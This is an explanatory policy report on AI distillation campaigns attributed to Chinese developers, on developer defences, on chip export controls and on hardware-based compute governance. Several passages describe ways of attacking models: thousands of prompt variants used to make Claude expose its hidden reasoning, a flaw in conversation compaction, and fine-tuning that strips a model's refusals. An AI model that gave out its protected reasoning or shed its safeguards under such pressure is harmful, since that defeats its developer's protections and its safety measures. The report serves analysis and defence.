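Some distillers could use real users' prompts instead of inventing their own. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from companies that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only American models.

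On 23 April, Michael Kratsios sent the heads of federal departments a White House memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote, without naming any company, that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the planned measures include sharing information with American developers and helping them coordinate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April, goes further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that it would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would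 authorise sanctions against them.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

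### The replies, and what outsiders can check

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry added that American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. When Kratsios made his accusation about Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that he offered no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

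Most of the public evidence is the accusers' own descriptions of what happened. Anthropic has published counts, dates, typical prompts and the ways it identified the companies. For example, it says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't verify this without the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

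Several organisations have described similar conduct, which makes large-scale collection likely. But their accounts are not fully independent, because the agencies draw partly on what the companies already disclosed. The evidence for Beijing's involvement is weaker. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as an inference rather than a documented finding.

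Parts of the agencies' account are also hard to reconcile with release dates. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek released later versions under the same names, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but Sonnet 4.5 appeared after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI itself published, so Moonshot could learn from it without a fraudulent account. These problems are a reason not to treat every entry in the lists as established, though they don't refute the main accusation.

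### Keeping distillers out

Anthropic responded in February by tightening identity checks on the kinds of account that distillers abused most, including those for education, security research and start-ups. These checks make false accounts harder to open, but they do little to stop someone who uses a stolen access key, because the key's owner has already passed them, or someone who buys recorded conversations and needs no account.

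Developers therefore also look for accounts that act together. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for a careful data analysis are unusual when they come from hundreds of accounts with shared payment details, even though a single such request is ordinary. Volume per account is a less reliable sign. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each, which a busy software company might also send. Moonshot's relay sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is about what an occasional user sends.

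A developer can also make the outputs less useful to distillers. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, while the full version stays in a protected form that Claude can use later in the same conversation. Distillers found ways to get Claude to turn that protected form back into text. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then made large-scale use of the few that worked.

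Anthropic added stronger measures over several months of 2026. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that they cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes how they work. Developer accounts created since 31 August can no longer alter certain earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to expose the model's reasoning, and older models with weaker protection can't read reasoning from newer ones. Two classifiers screen for extraction attempts. Anthropic also bans linked accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign begins, and since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests so that repeated attempts cost money.

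Nobody outside Anthropic has audited the result. The measurement covers reasoning taken from Anthropic's own platform, so it can't show whether distillers moved to another provider. The number of exchanges that remain also matters more than the percentage reduction. If the cut applied equally to a campaign like Alibaba's at its peak, a 90 percent reduction would leave 300,000 exchanges a day, twice the total Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. A 99 percent reduction would leave 30,000 a day.

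Similarly, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in a test, automated attackers recovered protected reasoning in an average of 54.0 percent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra, which had newer safeguards. That is a large improvement, but a distiller needs only one technique that works repeatedly. At the lower rate, a search of 12,000 attempts like the one Anthropic saw would produce about 24 successes to build on.

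New weaknesses also keep turning up. In late October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at the security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another and could have made distillation cheaper.

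### What detection costs honest users

Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many accounts if nearly all the accounts it examines are honest. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a detector catches 99 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag about 23,760 fraudulent accounts and about 100,000 honest ones.

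| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 24,000 | 23,760 |
| Honest | 99,976,000 | 99,976 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 123,736 |

Only 23,760 of the 123,736 flagged accounts, or about 19 percent, are fraudulent. If the developer banned every flagged account, about four out of five banned accounts would belong to honest customers.

A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the detector caught every fraudulent account, only 19 percent of the accounts it flagged would be fraudulent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise that share to about 70 percent. Requiring two independent signals, each with the original error rates, would raise it to more than 99 percent, with only about 100 honest accounts flagged. But real signals are seldom independent. For example, a company with a legitimate reason to run thousands of similar requests through several accounts can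 look suspicious in both wording and timing.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent for its new classifiers. The rates in the example apply to accounts, but classifiers usually assess individual requests. If the rate were 0.1 percent per request, a customer who sent 1,000 ordinary requests a day would have about one blocked, and might still be charged for it.

The harm from wrongly flagging a user depends on the penalty. An extra identity check takes an honest user a few minutes, a blocked request denies them one answer, and a ban can stop their business. The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning. They advise against telling the suspects, because suspects who knew would look for a way around the change. The Next Web points out that a customer flagged by mistake would then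 get worse answers without knowing it.

Secretly altered answers could also distort safety research. Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities sends many similar prompts and often asks for detailed reasoning, much as a distiller does. If the developer secretly weakened the answers, the tester would underestimate the model's abilities. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but that works only if the developer knows who those people are.

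Blocking distillation also costs the developer money. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A smaller provider that needs the income has more reason to let the copying continue.

### Sharing signals between competitors

A distiller can divide its work among several developers' models so that no developer sees the whole campaign. Before it released GLM-5.3, Zhipu built hacking exercises from public lists of vulnerabilities and, by Anthropic's account, collected solutions from another American developer's best model. It used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions, so Anthropic saw the grading and the other developer presumably saw the solutions.

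The same campaign shows how one developer's defences can shift the problem to another. Zhipu first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of its cyber safeguards. It then moved to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker safeguards. If developers warned one another, a distiller would have fewer models to turn to.

Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. NSTM-4 and the September advisory both call for more of this sharing. SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not settle who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

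Developers that share information about suspicious accounts need some legal protection because they are competitors. American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals about prices or about whom they will refuse to serve. If three leading developers jointly banned a company because one of them accused it, that company could call the ban an illegal boycott. Sharing network addresses and patterns of wording is safer than sharing customer lists, particularly if each developer decides on its own what to do about an account. Congress passed a law in 2015 that shielded companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged signs of cyber threats, but its definition of a threat excluded conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. The law might cover information about stolen access keys but might not cover information about a developer that pays for its own subscriptions and misuses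 the answers.

### How much comes from copying

The number of exchanges shows how hard a developer tried to copy a model, but not how much the developer gained. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the critical core of the six companies' work. Kratsios made a more modest claim in NSTM-4, writing that the copies sell for less than American models but do not reproduce their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

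Distilled text can make up only a small part of such a model's training data. If the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot averaged 2,000 tokens each, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, they would total 46 billion tokens, or about 0.3 percent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2. Distillation could not supply the pretraining, the model's design or the chips to train it. But a small amount of text can have a large effect late in training, just as a few hundred examples can remove a model's refusals.

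Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only near the end of its work on Kimi K3, because Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was offline for nearly three weeks that month, and Kimi K3 appeared in July. Moonshot could have used data from older models, such as Opus, earlier.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model. One copy was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and the other on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The first solved 47 percent of the problems from a mathematics competition, and the second solved 72.6 percent. For this small model, copying a much stronger one was therefore cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 is a very large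 model near the front of the field, so it may have had less to gain from copying another model than this small one did.

An earlier experiment was less favourable to distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. These models copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human judges, but they hardly improved on tasks that the collected answers did not cover. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that abilities spread to subjects barely present in the data. The 2023 models were weaker and learned from answers rather than long reasoning, which may explain the difference.

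OpenAI's study of hacking ability tests how much a student model gains from seeing another model's exact reasoning. Every student starts from the same pretrained model. The baseline student learns from what customers normally see (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use), and another student also learns from the exact reasoning. The difference in their hacking ability measures what a developer protects by hiding its model's reasoning. The comparison can't show how good Kimi K3 would have been without distillation, because both students learn from another model's outputs.

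GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are consistent with the idea that a model trained on another model's outputs gains the abilities its developer collects data on. Zhipu sought hacking data, and GLM-5.3's reported results in exploit writing were strong, while Kimi K3 was much weaker in exploit writing than in general ability. But Zhipu may also have put more of its own research into hacking, so comparing these two models isn't enough to confirm the idea.

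A direct answer would require training a model twice from the same starting point with equal compute, once with the distilled data and once with data the developer had produced itself. No company is likely to pay for that at the size of Kimi K3, but an institute could do it with a smaller open-weight model. Auditors with access to Moonshot's training records could at least establish how much text from Claude was used in training, and at what stage.

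Anthropic's new defences allow a rougher test. If the accused companies depend heavily on distillation, their next models should fall further behind, particularly in skills that need long reasoning, while those of open-weight developers who do not distil closed models should not. Raschka's 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December shows no such slowdown, but Moonshot may have collected the data for that model before the defences took effect. A fair comparison needs models trained mostly on data gathered since then, and must allow for differences in chips and for distillers who switched to a less protected model.

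## Independent training and control of computing power

If distillation becomes harder, developers outside the agreements will have to do more of the work themselves, which requires compute. Unlike code, research papers and published weights, which cost nothing to copy, advanced chips are physical objects that must be made, shipped, housed and powered, so a government can count them and stop them at a border.

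### Why governments control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues for governing AI through compute because authorities can detect large amounts of it, measure it and deny it to a particular buyer, and because very few firms produce it. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

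The number of chips determines how long a training run takes. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2023, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and training typically achieves around 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁵ operations, which Kimi K3 probably exceeded, would occupy 20,000 H100s for

10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks. With 750 H100s it would take more than a year.

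This kind of control does not prevent smaller jobs such as fine-tuning. The same 750 chips could be used to remove Kimi K3's refusals within about four minutes. Export rules also apply only to certain buyers, so an American or French company without a developer agreement can buy as many chips as it can afford.

### Export rules and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules measure a chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits each operation handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

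The export controls have loosened as well as tightened. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China. Since then it has decided case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covers chips up to a TPP of about 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, and caps shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are above the TPP limit. A memo in May reaffirmed the ban on selling them to Chinese companies, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

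Smugglers typically use a front company in a third country to order the servers and send them on. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The width of that range is a sign of weak monitoring. The $160 million network that American prosecutors broke up had moved about 5,300 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each, or less than 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024.

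American officials have also hidden trackers in some shipments, Reuters reported in August 2025. But chips still get through, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia's B300s, part of the Blackwell line, recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

### The accusation against Moonshot

Chinese developers can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

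On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, which are banned Blackwell chips, and of remotely using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded". Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day, according to Hamit (2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). In a later reply to the distillation charge, it told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's performance came from original changes to the model's architecture, but that reply did not address the chips.

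Selling Blackwell servers to a company headquartered in China required a licence wherever the seller delivered them. The legal status of renting them was less clear, because BIS had earlier advised that renting was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If Moonshot only rented the chips in Thailand, it may have used a gap in the rules without breaking them.

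The claim that it used chips abroad has some independent support. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing Kimi K3. The sources are anonymous, and their account does not establish that anyone smuggled the chips. Kratsios gave no quantity, so his accusation doesn't show how much of the training depended on them.

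### The rental rule of November 2026

BIS moved to close the gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

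The rule anticipates several ways around it:

- A customer could split its work between sites. The limit therefore applies to "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that a network joins so that they share resources and workloads as a whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- A customer could rent through a middleman. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that indirect access counts, and that a supplier must treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign.
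- An operator could use chips it already has. If it starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, it needs a licence too.
- Another company could do the training. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule covers compute used to train or supply models for the restricted companies.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the United Arab Emirates among these countries. The law firm also notes that the rule deletes the entry for model weights, which was never enforced, from the export control list. Operators already renting to Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

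A Chinese developer can still rent computing power just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, or rent through a company whose true owner is hard to trace. BIS can punish a foreign operator mainly by cutting off its future chip supplies. That is a serious threat to a growing data centre, but an operator that already has all the chips it wants has little reason to fear it.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which contradicts its earlier advice. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the necessary authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the drafting of the rule, which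 WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government disagreed internally about whether to issue it.

### The reported effect on Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release date for GLM-5.5. People familiar with the matter blame the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the rental rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

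The rule can hardly have caused the original delay, because it took effect only on 19 November and existing providers did not have to stop at once. So far, the claim that it will affect GLM-5.5 is an insider's forecast. Zhipu also had another model to release, GLM-5.4, which it published on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

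Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. According to the same report, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to compute abroad, since Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall. Kimi K4 would then appear around mid-2027. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. The rule applies there too, but European data centres can get new chips more easily because they don't need the additional licences that now apply in Southeast Asia.

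### Reporting large training runs

Governments have also tried to learn who is training large models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

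The binding requirements that remain are state laws such as California's and the EU rule that a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. All of them rely on the developer to count the operations in its own training runs. A developer that wants to hide a run won't report it, so researchers have proposed several ways to get the information from the hardware.

### Chips that prove their location

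A smuggled chip would be easier to find if it could prove where it is. The main method measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time that has passed.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

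d = 100 × t,

where t is the round trip in milliseconds. Suppose a chip is registered in Singapore and a server there gets its answer after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 500 kilometres away, while Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it arrive sooner. An answer after 30 milliseconds would prove little, because it allows for 3,000 kilometres, or for a slow connection in Singapore.

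A location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another device, or if the chip is never online. A chip that stops responding may be in China or switched off, so someone has to inspect the site in person. More importantly, the check does not identify the customer, so the GB300s in Thailand would have passed it while Moonshot was using them.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre operators check the location of their chips, starting with its Blackwell chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it was also introduced in the House. The bill would require location checks for export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law, and would require exporters to report chips that have been moved or tampered with.

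### Hardware that limits or records use

A more ambitious design would limit what a chip's owner can do with it. RAND examined two such designs in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). In the first, a chip slows down or stops if its digital licence expires, and the seller could refuse to renew the licence of a stolen chip. In the second, each chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. The group might be large enough to run a model but too small to train a leading one.

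Ordinary processors already have some of the components that RAND's designs need. Intel, for example, has sold server chips with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence. But no manufacturer is known to sell an AI chip with either design. Nvidia publicly opposes remote "kill switches" because it says hackers could use them too. The objection is reasonable, since anyone who stole the licensing key could also disable computers in legitimate use, such as a hospital's.

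Chips could also record what they have done. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights it is working on. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and ask the owner which training run each fingerprint came from. The owner would hand over records of the run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that they produce the same weights.

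Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. If an undeclared run used 1 percent of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. Sampling works only if the inspectors know about every chip the company has. Researchers have tested parts of the checking procedure on small language models, but chips do not yet store the fingerprints it requires.

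### Telling training from ordinary use

A data centre operator might be willing to let a customer run models but not train them. The two leave different traces. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one task for weeks, exchange updates after every step and regularly save the weights. When a model is serving users, many small groups of chips work separately, and demand rises and falls with the time of day. The operator can see much of this from power use and network traffic without reading the customer's data.

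Reinforcement learning is hard to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of that stage writing answers and only then adjusts its weights. A customer can also disguise training by adding useless traffic or exchanging updates less often. A stricter operator could limit the connections between groups of chips so that they can carry answers but not updates. It could also save some of the answers and rerun the same requests on the declared model to see whether the answers match. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such checks in a large data centre against a customer determined to cheat.

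| Measure | Status | Bill that would require it |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Available as optional software | Chip Security Act |
| Expiring licence | Exists for features of ordinary processors, only a design for AI chips | None, though the Chip Security Act calls for a study of further mechanisms |
| Limit on connections between chips | Design | None |
| Record of training | Small-scale experiments | None |
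| Check on training or ordinary use | Operators can watch power and traffic, but cheating is possible | None |

Like the other pending bills, the Chip Security Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. Even if it passes, millions of chips already sold will lack any feature that needs new hardware.

### Chinese chips

China can weaken the controls by making its own chips, but these are still far behind. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 4-bit precision, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 35 × 10¹⁵ in demanding work such as training, about 17.5 times as many. The Rubin's memory is about five times as fast.

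A developer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if China could produce enough. Export restrictions prevent SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, from buying the best production equipment, and its capacity remains a bottleneck, as the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's total output in 2026 would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

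Large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible. In 2025 Huawei described training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. But the Financial Times reported the same year that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run and gone back to Nvidia. The November rule gives Chinese companies another reason to solve such problems. SBS reports that MiniMax's chief executive promised the next day to adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster, and that Alibaba's chief executive expects domestic chips to support all of the company's training. The restrictions may therefore delay Chinese developers now but make them harder to restrict later.

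### Training spread over many sites

Rules aimed at large data centres would be less effective if a developer could train on many small ones. Doing so is difficult because in ordinary training, all chips exchange updates after every step, often within seconds. For a model of Kimi K3's size, each full exchange of 5.6 terabytes would take more than 12 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

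Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, reduces how often training sites need to exchange updates. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps, then sends the others only the total change in its weights. All sites apply the average change and continue training. Later methods also compress the changes. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some computation, and the waste tends to grow with the number of sites.

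In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens across three continents, which took about 6 × 10²² operations. As of spring 2026, the largest model trained this way over the ordinary internet was apparently Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²³ operations. Kimi K3 probably took at least 20 times as many operations as Covenant-72B.

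Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest runs of this kind had been growing about twentyfold a year but were still around 1,000 times smaller than the leading ones, which were growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. It will probably take longer, because such rapid growth is easier from a small base. A company with its own fast fibre faces much looser limits. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, and Epoch AI considers a run spread over about two dozen American sites technically feasible.

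A group of volunteers is therefore unlikely to train a frontier-scale model soon, but a well-funded developer could use several mid-sized data centres. Training a model as large as Kimi K3 commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes in total, which fits on 560 H100s, so a site below the American rental limit could hold a full copy of the model. Ten such sites with 750 H100s each could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 39 days if no computation were wasted. The rule would probably count the sites as linked, but each operator would see only its own part of the run.

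### More efficient methods and fixed thresholds

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

in two years. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would cover the first developer to build it and miss anyone who matched it two years later. To finish within 90 days, the first developer would need about 32,000 H100s and the second about 3,600. Including cooling, the power needed would fall from roughly 45 megawatts to 5, so the second run would also be much harder to notice. After about three and a half years, 750 H100s would be enough, which is the American rental limit.

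The threefold figure is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In January 2025, Dario Amodei estimated a fourfold improvement per year.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
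| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Amodei | 4 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

A rough check gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that training the March 2023 version of GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and was at least as good on most tests. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance therefore fell almost threefold per year, or more if DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better.

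Some estimates fall outside this range. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculated in late 2025 that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability might fall as much as 60-fold a year. His figure includes gains from better data, some of which may come from distillation. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the past improvement depended on scale, and that small models had benefited much less. A regulator could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but it would then have to supervise many more developers, most of them harmless. Or it could use the threshold only to decide which models to test, and base stricter duties on the results.

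### How much delay chip controls can buy

The halving time gives a simple estimate of how long a loss of chips delays a developer. If it loses half its compute, it has to wait until methods are twice as efficient, which takes about eight months (Ho and colleagues give a range of five to 14). If it loses 90 percent, the wait is about 27 months (17 to 47). Moonshot's forecast of at least six extra months per release would fit a loss of somewhat less than half. The calculation assumes that the developer finds no other chips and can use methods discovered elsewhere. It may underestimate the delay, because researchers also need compute to discover better methods.

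Some of the evidence that controls slow developers down comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The forecasts from inside Zhipu and Moonshot also suggest that controls slow development, though people there may exaggerate the effect to discourage further restrictions or excuse a late product.

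The evidence that controls prevent frontier-scale training is much weaker. Chinese developers published several frontier-scale models during four years of restrictions. But Kimi K3 was probably trained with the help of American chips abroad, which would mean the controls leaked. It is unclear whether Moonshot could have built the model without those chips. A tight rule on renting computing power has existed for only a few weeks.

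McGuire, who supports stricter controls, also argues for them as a way to gain time. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), he says that the United States can never control everyone outside its jurisdiction, and that other countries will match the abilities of its best models. A long lead would let the government write domestic safety rules carefully instead of improvising them. That benefit depends on how the government uses the extra months, and it ends for any given ability once a developer publishes the weights of a model that has it.

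## China's controls and agreements between states

Chip controls may delay Chinese developers, but only their own government can order them not to publish a finished model. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. None of these companies has an agreement with CAISI, and European law can apply to them only through their business in Europe. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

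If China closed these models, it would also affect governments that consider their AI their own. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, a large Japanese model with state funding, is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both countries would keep the weights they have but need another source for the next generation.

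### Openness and control in Chinese policy

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called on his audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Webster thinks that observers who took Xi's remark as a decision to keep publishing models whatever the risk read too much into one line. Xi next demanded "security and controllability", and he closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. The wording about open source also goes back to a 2017 government plan, when it could not have meant the weights of a large language model.

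Releasing open models has practical advantages for China. Chinese start-ups lack the chips to serve many customers while they train the next model, and publishing the weights lets others host the current one. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, because the government already checks identities online and monitors the platforms where anyone could reach a large audience. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models approach the abilities of Claude Mythos, China may decide some models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

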